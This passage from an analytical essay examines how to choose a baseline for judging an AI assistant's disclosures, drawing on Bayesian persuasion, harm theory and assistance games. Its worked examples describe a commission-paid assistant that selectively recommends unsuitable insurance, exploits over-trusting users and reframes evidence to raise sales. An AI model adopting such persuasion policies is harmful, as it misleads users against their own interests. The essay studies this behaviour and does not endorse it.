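# Choosing the baseline for judging what an AI assistant discloses to a user

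## The comparison behind any judgement of what an assistant reveals

An AI assistant that answers a user's question passes on some of the relevant information it has and leaves out the rest. The user then acts on the answer, for example by taking a medicine, signing a lease or buying a product. People who judge such answers ask whether the disclosure helped, harmed or manipulated the user. Economists, philosophers and lawyers studied these questions in the case of sellers, doctors and brokers long before AI assistants existed. Most of their accounts of help and harm compare what the speaker revealed, and what followed from it, with some alternative, which many of these writers call the baseline.

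The claim "this disclosure harmed the user" is incomplete until somebody names the alternative. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, draw a parallel with medicine, where we can't answer "was the treatment effective?" until we know whether to compare it with no treatment or with some other drug. They therefore make the baseline an input to any question about harm, alongside a causal model of the situation and a measure of how well off the person is.

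Philosophers disagree about how deep this dependence goes. Alastair Norcross argued in *Morality by Degrees* that an act makes someone better or worse off only relative to an alternative, and that the conversational context determines which alternative is appropriate. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account of harm against him. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds the "appropriate alternative" too hard to specify and would do without it. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that a speaker who uses one fixed comparison still has to know what would have happened if the agent had not acted, which could mean that the agent stood by or was never there. So even a philosopher who thinks that some acts simply harm has to specify a comparison.

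### Disclosure policies and four baselines

Economists model disclosure between a sender, who observes the state of the world, and a receiver, who does not. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) sets out the standard version. The receiver starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Before the state occurs, the sender commits to a rule that determines which message to send in each state, perhaps with some randomness. The sender then observes the state and sends the message the rule prescribes. The receiver updates the prior to a posterior belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. When the sender is an assistant and the receiver is a user, the rule is the assistant's disclosure policy, which determines what it says in each state it may observe.

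In the model, a disclosure policy amounts to a distribution of posterior beliefs whose average equals the prior, a result that *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) takes from earlier work in game theory. So if a rational user knows the assistant's policy, the assistant can raise their belief that a product suits them on some occasions only by lowering it on others.

Four alternatives recur as baselines for an assistant's policy:

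- Silence: the user decides on what they already believe.
- Full disclosure: the user learns everything relevant that the assistant knows.
- User-optimal disclosure: the assistant follows the policy that gives this user, with their actual limits of attention and understanding, the best expected result. Economists call it receiver-optimal.
- The trusted-adviser standard: the user hears what a competent and loyal adviser (in legal terms, a fiduciary) would have told them in the same position.

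Silence here means a policy rather than saying nothing on one occasion. *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks* (2022) defines "no disclosure" as a policy under which the chance of each message is the same whatever the state, so the posterior equals the prior. An assistant that praises every product it sells meets this definition. If it speaks up only about good products, a user who knows this learns something from its silence, so its policy no longer counts as no disclosure.

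### The insurance example

Suppose an assistant earns a commission on sales and advises a user on whether to buy insurance. The insurance has a 30% chance of suiting the user, and the assistant can tell whether it does. The user's payoff is 1 if they buy insurance that suits them or decline insurance that does not, and 0 otherwise. W is the user's average payoff under a given disclosure policy.

Under silence, the user has only the prior. Buying would be right 30% of the time and declining 70% of the time, so they decline, and W is 0.7. Under full disclosure, they always decide correctly, and W is 1.0. The user-optimal policy also gives 1.0, because this user has no limitations that would make them better off with less information. The trusted-adviser standard gives 1.0 too, because a loyal adviser who knew the answer would share it. These last three baselines can give different values of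 W for users who misread what they hear or whose preferences change as they learn.

The effect of an assistant's disclosure is then a subtraction:

effect = W(assistant's policy) − W(baseline)

Suppose the assistant gives the right advice 90% of the time, whether or not the insurance suits the user. If it recommends buying, the user's belief that the insurance suits them rises from 30% to about 79%, and they buy. If it recommends declining, that belief falls to about 5%, and they decline. W is 0.9. The assistant's effect is +0.2 measured against silence and −0.1 measured against full disclosure. A developer could correctly quote the first figure, and a critic could correctly quote the second.

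The 0.7 and the 1.0 both assume a user who makes perfect use of what they know. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) calls values like these the rational baseline and the rational benchmark, and calls the gap between them (here 0.3) the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a signal. Real people may misinterpret AI advice or give it too much or too little weight, so a user given full disclosure can still end up below 1.0, and possibly below 0.7.

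### What the baseline decides

A rival assistant that gives the right advice 80% of the time has a W of 0.8. Its effect is +0.1 against silence and −0.2 against full disclosure. Both figures are 0.1 below those of the better assistant, and the same would hold for any other baseline b:

[W(A) − W(b)] − [W(B) − W(b)] = W(A) − W(B)

For one user and one measure of payoff, the choice of baseline cannot change which of two assistants ranks higher, because the same baseline is subtracted from both. A developer who only wants to know which of them to release can therefore ignore the baseline. Richens and colleagues note that, similarly, the medical treatment with the best average outcome also has the largest average improvement over no treatment. This doesn't hold for comparisons across different users, because a user with an expert in the family has different things to lose than a user with nobody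 to ask.

The baseline determines whether the effect is positive or negative, and therefore which users have been harmed, whether the assistant's developer is to blame for anything, and which disclosure policies pass a test. Both assistants above would pass if the rule required an assistant to leave users no worse off than silence would. Neither would pass if the rule required it to do as well as full disclosure, and only one would pass if the threshold were 0.85.

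The ranking result also has an exception, which matters to anyone who thinks that causing a loss is worse than failing to provide a gain. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, because half of the patients unaffected by the first treatment recover anyway. But the second treatment kills 10% of all patients who take it when they would have lived without it, and the first kills none. The researchers therefore split an action's effect into expected benefit minus expected harm, case by case, and let a decision-maker give extra weight to the harm.

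The same split works for the insurance. Call the 90% assistant "even-handed", and compare it with a "cautious" assistant that recommends the insurance in 60% of the cases where it suits the user and never where it does not. The cautious assistant has a W of 0.88. Against silence it harms nobody, because it never talks a user into a bad purchase, while the even-handed assistant does so in 7% of all cases. Against full disclosure both do harm, the cautious one more often. If each unit of harm incurs an additional penalty of one unit, the ranking depends on the baseline:

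| Assistant | Average payoff | Harm against silence | Payoff less penalty | Harm against full disclosure | Payoff less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Cautious | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The cautious assistant ranks best if the baseline is silence, but the even-handed one ranks best if the baseline is full disclosure. Anyone who wants an assistant to "first, do no harm" therefore has to choose a baseline before ranking the candidates.

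### What would have happened otherwise

The causal baseline is whatever would have happened without the assistant's disclosure. Silence is often a poor estimate of this, because a user who got no answer from the assistant might have searched the web or asked a friend. The causal baseline can therefore include much more information than silence provides.

Suppose the user would otherwise have asked a friend who is right about such insurance 85% of the time. The causal baseline is then 0.85. The assistant with 80% accuracy is still 0.1 better than silence, but if its answer stops the user from calling the friend, it leaves them 0.05 worse off. If the user consults both, and the two make mistakes independently, the best strategy is to buy only when both say yes. The user is then right about 88% of the time, so the same assistant has raised their payoff by about 0.03. The effect of a disclosure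 therefore depends on whether it replaces other sources or adds to them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) accounts for this by defining the value of a signal as what it adds to the information a person already has. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a stricter baseline, the better of the human alone and the AI alone. A user who simply follows a good assistant gains nothing by that standard. It suits a study of human-AI teams better than a complaint about a disclosure.

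"Without the disclosure" is ambiguous. If a sales assistant had not sent one misleading pitch, it might have sent a worse one, and compared with that, the pitch it did send counts as a benefit. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman gives the example of a man who chokes someone and who would have dismembered him if he hadn't had anger-management training. The choking is plainly a harm, although the alternative was worse. Immerman concludes that the right comparison is with doing nothing to the person, which can differ from what would have happened without the act.

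Immerman's account has an unwelcome consequence for complaints about omissions. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than doing nothing would have, an assistant that stays silent about a dangerous exclusion has failed to help the user but has not harmed them. Immerman accepts the parallel conclusion about a neglected pet, arguing that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm.

People can also disagree about which disclosures were available. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. The manufacturer compares this with the worse collision that would have followed if the car had done nothing. Bob adds the option of an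 alert, and believes that he could then have avoided both the fence and the vehicle. If he is right about his driving, the car's failure to alert him left him worse off than he could have been. The formal analysis traces the disagreement to which alternatives are considered, but does not settle who is right.

### What the user had a right to

An entitlement baseline is what the user had a right to, whether or not they would have got it, while the other baselines are all things that might have happened. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces a similar distinction to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who separated the normally expected course of events from the morally required one. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat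 compared with what morality requires. The case is a reason not to judge assistants by common practice. In a market where most sellers hide the exclusions in their contracts, that standard would make an assistant that hides slightly fewer look generous.

Two situations can look the same and still differ in what someone had a right to. *Coercion* (Garnett 2018) describes two customers who urgently need a medicine, each facing a pharmacist who will hand it over only for $50. One pharmacist runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other holds a public post and has a duty to dispense the medicine for free, so only the second customer can reasonably demand the money back. Richens and colleagues reach a similar result about doing nothing. A doctor who withholds the treatment that clinical guidelines require harms the patient, because the doctor's conduct should be compared with giving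 that treatment. That comparison doesn't apply to a passer-by with no duty of care, who only fails to benefit the patient by not treating them.

Liability law tends to set the baseline by what the plaintiff was entitled to. According to Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, a court has to ask whether the plaintiff would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully, not only what would have happened without the defendant's act. For a speeding driver, this means asking whether the accident would have happened at the legal speed. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, argues that this can be difficult to prove, and proposes asking whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. For an assistant with a duty to mention an exclusion, the corresponding baselines are the same conversation with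 the exclusion mentioned and no conversation at all.

The same disclosure can be above a causal baseline and below an entitlement baseline. If the insurance user would otherwise have asked the friend, the 90% assistant leaves them 0.05 better off. But if they also had a right to full disclosure, it leaves them 0.1 short of what they were owed, so they can have grounds for complaint even though the assistant helped them.

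An entitlement baseline is weak because someone must first establish the entitlement. Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave this open. Their definition of harm includes a default level of well-being, which the person applying it must supply and defend. On their account, whether a diner harms a waiter by not tipping depends on whether waiters in that country can expect tips. Their example of a hospital's AI system is a closer parallel to AI assistants. The system reads scans more accurately overall than humans do, but it misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system. Immerman adds that duty and harm are independent, since a person can harm someone while doing what they ought. An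 entitlement baseline cannot identify harm of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer, a leading theorist of coercion, held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim.

### Welfare, beliefs and choices

W measures welfare, or how well the user's decision turns out for them. A critic may care instead about what the user came to believe or what they chose, and the three can change separately. Suppose a vague hint from the assistant leaves the user with a belief of 45% on some occasions and 20% on others. These beliefs carry more information than the flat 30% the user started with, but the user still declines in both cases, and their average payoff remains 0.7. The hint changed the user's beliefs, so it is relevant to an accusation of deception, but it changed none of their choices,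 so it doesn't support an accusation of steering.

Choices can also change a lot while average welfare stays the same, as happens when the commission-paid assistant uses the disclosure policy that maximizes its sales.

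## Persuasion models with fixed preferences: silence and full disclosure

The commission-paid assistant earns the same amount on every sale, whether or not the insurance suits the user. Economists work out its best disclosure policy with the sender-receiver model from the previous section, called Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome. The insurance example uses the same numbers, so it has the same solution, with the assistant in place of the prosecutor and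 a sale in place of a conviction.

### The policy that sells the most

Under silence nobody buys, and under full disclosure 30% of users do. To sell more, the assistant has to recommend the insurance to some users it doesn't suit. Suppose it always recommends insurance that suits the user, and recommends unsuitable insurance with probability x. After a recommendation, the user's belief that the insurance suits them is

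0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The user buys if this is at least 50%. At exactly 50% they are indifferent, and by assumption they then do what the assistant prefers. The belief falls to 50% at x = 3/7. With a higher x the user would stop buying, and with a lower x the assistant would make fewer sales. At x = 3/7 it recommends the insurance in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and the user follows the advice every time.

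This policy is sender-optimal, meaning that no other policy produces more sales. The user's beliefs must average to the prior of 30%, and each sale requires a belief of at least 50%, so the share of sales cannot exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

In the 40% of cases where the assistant advises against buying, the user declines and is always right. In the other 60%, they buy and are right half the time. The user's payoff W is therefore 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same as under silence and 0.3 less than under full disclosure. The user gains nothing from the advice, while the assistant sells twice as much as it would under full disclosure.

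An auditor who read this assistant's conversations might still be impressed. The assistant tells four users in ten not to buy, is right each time, and never lets a user miss insurance that suits them. This candour makes the sales possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car is not for them, and so gains just enough credibility to make the remaining customers willing to buy. They show more generally that if the sender has a least-preferred action, a receiver who takes it is certain that it is right, and a receiver left with any doubt is, special cases aside, indifferent between two actions.

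In this example, giving the assistant a small stake in the user's welfare does not give the user even a small share of the value. If the developer deducts part of the commission for each unsuitable sale, the assistant still earns something on those sales and keeps the same policy. It switches to full disclosure only when the penalty exceeds the commission. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump for a lobbyist whose ideal policy is a weighted mix of what is best for society and a fixed target. The lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if more than half the weight is on society's interest, and no study if less than half is.

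### A floor and a ceiling for rational users

The sales-maximizing assistant gives the user the same payoff as silence would. No policy could give a rational user a lower payoff, because the user can always ignore the advice. Even an assistant that tried to minimize the user's payoff could only reduce it to 0.7. No policy could beat full disclosure either, because a user who knows everything the assistant knows could reproduce any advice it might have given.

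The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. One disclosure policy is a garbling of another if someone could produce its messages by adding noise to the other's, without looking at the facts again. Blackwell showed that a garbled policy is never better for a rational decision-maker, whatever their payoffs. He also showed the converse, that if every decision-maker does at least as well with one policy as with another, the second is a garbling of the first. Silence is a garbling of every policy, and every policy is a garbling of full disclosure.

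Most pairs of policies have no such order. For example, neither the sender-optimal policy nor the even-handed assistant that is right 90% of the time is a garbling of the other. Our user does better with the even-handed assistant, by 0.9 to 0.7. A second user, for whom suitable insurance is worth 20 instead of 1, does better with the sender-optimal policy. This user averages about 6.0 with the even-handed assistant, which sometimes talks them out of insurance they badly need, and 6.4 with the sender-optimal policy, which never does. Which assistant is better therefore depends on what is at stake for the user. Silence and full disclosure, however, are the lower and upper limits for every rational user, which is a good reason to use them as baselines when an assistant serves millions of people with different needs.

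This lower limit makes silence a very weak test. If the rule is that an assistant must leave users no worse off on average than silence would, every policy passes in this model, including the one a seller would design purely to raise sales. Full disclosure is too strict a test, because a policy fails if it leaves the user even slightly worse off than full disclosure would.

The floor also depends on what else the user consults. Suppose the user can still ask the friend, who is right 85% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the assistant's messages. If the user declines whenever the assistant advises against buying, and otherwise does what the friend says, the user is right 91% of the time. If the user drops the friend and relies on the assistant, that falls to 70%. The same sales policy therefore leaves the user 0.06 above the causal baseline in the first case and 0.15 below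 it in the second.

### Who gains and who loses

The average of 0.7 hides a lot of movement. Under silence every user declines. Under the sender-optimal policy:

- 30% of users buy insurance that suits them and that they would otherwise have missed.
- 30% buy insurance that doesn't suit them and that they would otherwise have declined.
- 40% decline, rightly, as they would have done anyway.

Gains and losses cancel, so the average effect is zero, and a regulator who looks only at average payoffs would find nothing wrong. If we count harm case by case, as Richens and colleagues propose, the policy harms three users in ten even compared with silence, because each of them would have been better off if the assistant had told them nothing.

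The losses also fall on the users whom the insurance doesn't suit. Their payoff drops from 1 under silence to 4/7, or about 0.57, under the sender-optimal policy, while the payoff of users whom it does suit rises from 0 to 1. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2023) consider a population of people of different types, where each person's welfare depends on what an outside observer believes about their type. They ask when an information policy can avoid such trade-offs by making every type strictly better off than under no information.

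Their answer uses an imaginary planner who gives each type a weight and maximizes the weighted sum of welfare. Some policy makes every type strictly better off if and only if the planner would prefer some disclosure to none under every possible set of weights. In the insurance example, the user, who doesn't know their own type, plays the observer. A planner who gave weight only to the unsuited users would choose silence, which already gives them the highest possible welfare, so no policy strictly benefits both groups. Full disclosure and the cautious assistant that never recommends unsuitable insurance both meet a weaker standard, under which nobody loses and somebody gains.

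Doval and Smolin also give a condition to check for each type separately. Information about a person tends, on average, to move the observer's belief towards the truth about them, so different types face different mixes of beliefs under the same policy. To account for this, Doval and Smolin multiply a type's welfare at each belief by the ratio of the believed to the prior probability of that type. If the resulting curve is strictly convex near the prior for every type, spreading beliefs out around the prior raises the curve's average, and all types can gain. If the curve is concave for even one type, no policy can strictly benefit everyone.

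In one of Doval and Smolin's examples, consumers want a third party to be as unsure as possible about which of two types they are, and 30% belong to the rarer type. Any disclosure then hurts at least one type, and full disclosure is the worst policy for both. In another example, an online marketplace can help both types of consumer by giving a seller some information about who is likely to pay high prices. With their numbers, the marketplace can identify half of the high-value consumers and leave the rest indistinguishable from the low-value ones. The seller then charges everyone else its lowest price, and expected welfare rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for high-value consumers and from 0.2 to 0.6 for low-value ones.

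In both examples, someone other than the consumer receives the information, so the consumer cannot ignore it. The argument that a rational user does no worse than under silence therefore no longer applies. When an assistant passes facts about its user to a seller or an insurer, silence is a serious test, because many policies would leave the user worse off than silence would.

### How much of the value a seller leaves to the user

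Advice about one product leaves the user with none of the value of the information, but advice on many questions at once can leave them with some of it. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions, which they write as a string of n bits. The user guesses each bit and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever the truth. With one bit and a 30% chance that it is 1, this is the insurance example.

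Let R0 be the expected number of correct guesses under silence. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses a sender-optimal policy, the user's expected number of correct guesses R satisfies

R ≤ (n + R0) / 2

The proof has three steps. Let S be the expected number of bits the user guesses are 1, P the expected number that really are 1, and M the largest S the AI could achieve if it could handle each bit separately. A bit with probability p of being 1 contributes 2p or 1 to M, whichever is smaller (60% in the insurance example).

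1. If a bit is really 0, the user can guess it correctly or guess 1, but not both. If it is really 1, a guess of 1 does both. Adding up over all bits gives R + S ≤ n + P, so whatever the AI gains beyond a certain point comes at the user's expense.
2. The AI can always secure at least (M + P)/2. To do so, it draws a second, decoy string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without saying which is real. The user considers them equally likely, so wherever either string has a 1, a guess of 1 is at least as good as a guess of 0. A sender-optimal policy must do at least this well, so S ≥ (M + P)/2.
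3. A user with only the prior gets R0 = n + P − M. Substituting the second step into the first gives R ≤ n + (P − M)/2, which equals (n + R0)/2.

Guessing from the prior is right at least half the time, so R0 is at least n/2, and therefore R is at most 3/2 times R0.

The expression (n + R0)/2 shows the limit on the user's payoff more clearly than the fraction 3/2. R0 is the user's payoff under silence and n is their payoff under full disclosure, so the bound is the midpoint between the two baselines. An AI that optimizes for its own goal therefore gives the user at most half of the value of its information. It may give much less, because Yachbes and Tardos prove an upper bound on the user's gain, and the only lower bound is still the payoff under silence.

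If the bits are independent, the gain is zero, because the AI can make the user indifferent on each question separately without revealing anything about the others. An assistant that sells ten unrelated insurance policies, each with a 30% chance of suiting the user, leaves them with 7 correct decisions out of 10 on average, as silence would. If the bits are nearly independent, the gain is small. It is at most ηn when the true prior gives every string at least 1 − η times the probability it would have under independence.

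Correlated bits are harder for the AI to manage because a message that raises the user's belief about one bit also shifts their beliefs about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit case in which the user gets 3.1 correct guesses under silence and 3.9 under the best sender-optimal policy, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One message in that policy leaves the user certain of four of the six bits, but the policy as a whole provides only 0.8 of the 2.9 extra correct guesses that full disclosure would. The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is unknown.

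These results weaken the case for silence as a baseline, because an AI with no concern for the user can sometimes beat silence by a quarter. They also suggest the midpoint as a better threshold, since in this model an assistant whose users do better than the midpoint cannot be following a sender-optimal policy. In the insurance example the midpoint is 0.85, so the assistant with 90% accuracy clears it and the one with 80% accuracy doesn't. We can't infer an assistant's motives from a score below the midpoint, because an honest assistant might be inaccurate. The model also assumes that every question counts equally and that the AI knows all the answers, so the threshold would need reworking before use on a real product.

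### Users who trust too little or too much

Everything so far assumes that the user knows the assistant's policy and draws the right conclusions from it. Kamenica (2019) includes this assumption in the definition of the field, which concerns decision-makers who understand how the information is generated. Without that understanding, W can fall below its level under silence. If a user believes whatever the assistant says, the assistant has no reason to limit its recommendations to 3/7 of the unsuitable cases. It recommends the insurance to everyone, and the user always buys. W falls to 0.3, which is 0.4 below silence and 0.7 below full disclosure.

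A user who follows every recommendation gets W = 1 − 0.7x, where x is again the share of unsuitable cases in which the assistant recommends buying. At x = 3/7, this trusting user makes the same choices as the rational user, and both get 0.7. But the assistant knows that the rational user, unlike the trusting one, would stop buying if x were any higher.

Distrusting a signal, on the other hand, is fairly safe for the user. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) model users who give a signal too little weight, so that their belief ends up partway between the prior and the belief that Bayes' rule would give. They prove that such users never do worse on average than under silence. This is because, if a partial shift in belief is enough to change the user's decision, the full shift to the correct belief would favour the change even more.

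The formula can be applied to users who give a signal too much weight, though the proof does not cover this case. For the insurance example, the table shows what happens when the assistant knows how the user reacts and chooses its best policy given that reaction.

| How the user treats a recommendation | Share of users who buy | W | Effect against silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct weight | 43% | 0.87 | +0.17 |
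| Correct weight | 60% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Double the correct weight | 75% | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Complete trust | 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The sceptical user does much better than the rational one, because the assistant needs stronger evidence to make a sale and so has to disclose more. This works only if the assistant knows the user is sceptical. If it assumed the user was rational and used the standard policy, the user would never buy and would get 0.7. Pan and colleagues show that a user can also benefit from the sender's mistake. In one of their examples with three possible actions, the user gets 0.30 from a sender who wrongly assumes they are rational and 0.25 from a sender who knows they are not. They also describe an algorithm that uses only the user's choices to learn quickly how strongly the user reacts. The sender's total loss grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of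 interactions.

Real populations contain both rational users and users who trust the assistant completely, and the rational ones can protect the trusting ones. Suppose the assistant has to treat them all alike. If it holds back to x = 3/7, it sells to 60% of all users. If it recommends the insurance to everyone, the rational users ignore it and it sells to all the trusting ones. Holding back therefore sells more as long as trusting users make up less than 60% of the population. Above that share, the assistant does better by recommending the insurance to everyone, and the trusting users' expected payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.3. An assistant that can tell its users apart has no need to hold back with the trusting ones.

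Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded, limited rationality may be involved. A developer who found that users did worse on average than under silence would therefore have reason to suspect that users had misunderstood how the assistant chooses what to say. The silence baseline can detect that kind of exploitation, but not a seller who takes the whole value of the information from a user who fully understands what the seller is doing.

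### Sellers who make no commitment

Once a commission-paid assistant sees that the insurance doesn't suit a particular user, it has an incentive to recommend the insurance anyway instead of following the 3/7 policy. The model assumes the assistant is committed to the policy, which prevents this. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider commitment a reasonable approximation where the law requires disclosure, where an organization has a fixed procedure or a reputation to keep, or where the receiver can watch the test themselves. An AI assistant's policy is fixed in the sense that it is part of the software, but few users could find out what it is.

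If the assistant can say anything without penalty and nobody can check its claims, it will recommend the insurance every time. A rational user expects this, ignores the advice and gets 0.7. So the user is no worse off without commitment, but the assistant loses its sales.

Evidence that the user can verify restores the assistant's advantage. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who privately runs some number of experiments and then chooses which results to reveal. The receiver can check any result they see but doesn't know how many others there were. Arieli and Stewart show that the sender can do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response that hurts the sender enough to deter deviations. The second condition always holds when the sender only wants to sell.

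In their construction, applied to the insurance example, the assistant can run one or more independent tests of whether the insurance suits the user, with a 50% chance after each test that it can run another. A test always comes out favourable when the insurance suits the user, and does so 3/11 of the time (about 27%) when it doesn't. The assistant runs as many tests as it can and shows the user one favourable result if it has any. When the insurance is unsuitable, it finds a favourable result 3/7 of the time, as under the sender-optimal policy. A user who took the result at face value would put the chance that the insurance suits them at 61%, while one who allows for the hidden tests would arrive at the correct 50%.

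This raises a problem for full disclosure as a baseline. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reports everything the investigation finds, as the law demands, yet the judge does no better than with no investigation, because the prosecutor designs one that clears only some of the innocent. Similarly, a developer could build an assistant that never looks closely at whether a product suits the user, and then truthfully claim that it discloses everything it knows. The user loses nothing relative to a baseline of what the assistant knew, and the loss of 0.3 appears only if the baseline also includes what the assistant could readily have found out.

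### When saying nothing is informative

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who cannot lie but can withhold information. Suppose a product comes in five equally likely grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the seller knows the grade and can prove it. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had an average product, of grade 3, sellers of grades 4 and 5 would prove their grade to get a better price. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have a grade between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers of grade 3 would prove theirs too. Sellers of grade 2 would then do the same, leaving only sellers of grade 1 silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It leaves buyers fully informed even though nobody has a duty to disclose.

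In the insurance example, one step is enough. If the assistant can prove that the insurance suits the user when it does, it always will, so a user who hears nothing concludes that the insurance doesn't suit them. The result is the same as under full disclosure, with W at 1.0, even though the seller has every reason to hide bad news.

The result differs from the sender-optimal policy because of what the seller knows. Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers are already fully informed, and buyers know it, while Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender can choose beforehand to be imperfectly informed. The argument for full disclosure is also weaker when buyers doubt that the seller is fully informed. If the assistant can find proof for only half of the users whom the insurance suits, silence lowers a user's belief that it suits them from 30% to about 18%, and W is 0.85. Unravelling also requires users to be suspicious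 of silence, which experimenters have tested.

So when someone complains about a misleading answer and asks what would have happened if the assistant had said nothing, they may be comparing the answer with a case in which the user learned a good deal from the silence, rather than with the silence baseline, where W is 0.7.

### Persuasion by interpretation

A persuader can also change minds without supplying any facts. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam consider a receiver who already has the data and a persuader who proposes a way to interpret it. The receiver adopts the proposed interpretation if it explains the data at least as well as their previous one, and doesn't take the persuader's motives into account.

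Suppose the user has a record of past insurance claims that is unrelated to whether the new insurance suits them. The user correctly thinks that 60% of people have a record like theirs, whether or not the insurance suits them. The assistant suggests that everyone whom the insurance suits has such a record, but only 3/7 of other people do. This story fits equally well, because it also implies that 60% of people have the record (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). But it raises the user's belief that the insurance suits them from 30% to 50%, so the user buys it. If the user had the other kind of record, which 40% of people have, the assistant could have told a different story that fit just as well and also raised the user's belief.

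This user buys every time and gets 0.3. The assistant picks the story after seeing the record, so the user's beliefs no longer average out to the prior. This removes the constraint that limited the seller to 60% of users in the Bayesian model.

If the assistant knows nothing beyond the record, silence and full disclosure give the same result, since the user already has all the facts. W is 0.7 and the loss is 0.4 under both baselines. But the assistant would not breach a rule that only required it to reveal every relevant fact. To catch this kind of persuasion, an evaluator has to compare the user's decision with the one a sound reading of the same facts would support.

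The models also differ on how far better explanations protect users. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a persuader can mislead more when the true account fits the data poorly, because a false account can more easily fit better. If an honest adviser admits that the user's record looks like chance, the user may instead believe a seller who has a neat story about it. The comparison with full disclosure gives the right answer only for a user who can make good use of the information, and in other models users with limited attention or understanding do better with less of it.

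## Models in which users do better with less than everything

The argument that no policy can beat full disclosure depends on three assumptions: the user never picks the worse option by mistake, reading and thinking take no time or effort, and the user values information only as a means to better decisions. When one of these assumptions fails, the best policy for the user can leave something out. In most of the models below, the assistant has the same goal as the user, so it isn't withholding information to make a sale.

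### Users who make mistakes

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant that shares its user's goals would ever obstruct what the user sees. In an assistance game, a human and an AI receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows which outcomes are rewarded. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the state of the world and may see things the other doesn't. At each step both players act, and their actions change the world and affect what each observes next. A player's policy determines their next action from everything they have seen and done so far. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total reward.

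An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation, whatever the human did. In Blackwell's terms, what the human sees is a garbling of what they could have seen. Because the two actions must have the same effects, the definition excludes cases where the assistant hides something as a side effect of useful work.

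In one example, a user must run a command with one of two settings, called flags. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, and all four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can show the full manual page, which tells the user which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which tells them only which is better. Showing the summary counts as interference because the manual would have told the user more.

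A rational user would get 4.00 on average with either text. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that the user is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they pick each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff). Such a user makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a higher β makes them more reliable. If the expected payoffs of the two flags differ by d, the chance of picking the better one is

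1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

At β = 1 the three policies give these results:

- Silence: the flags look equally good, so the user picks at random and gets 2.00 on average.
- Full manual: half the time the difference is 7, and the user picks the better flag 99.9% of the time. The other half it is 1, and they do so only 73% of the time. The average payoff is 3.86.
- Short summary: the expected difference is always 4, and the user picks the better flag 98% of the time. The average payoff is 3.93.

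The summary is therefore the best of the three for this user, though it beats the manual by only 0.07. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as more complicated and easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't include its length or difficulty. The summary does better because a user who reads the manual sometimes learns that little is at stake and then chooses carelessly.

The ranking changes with β:

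| User | Silence | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 0.3) | 2.00 | 3.41 | 3.07 |
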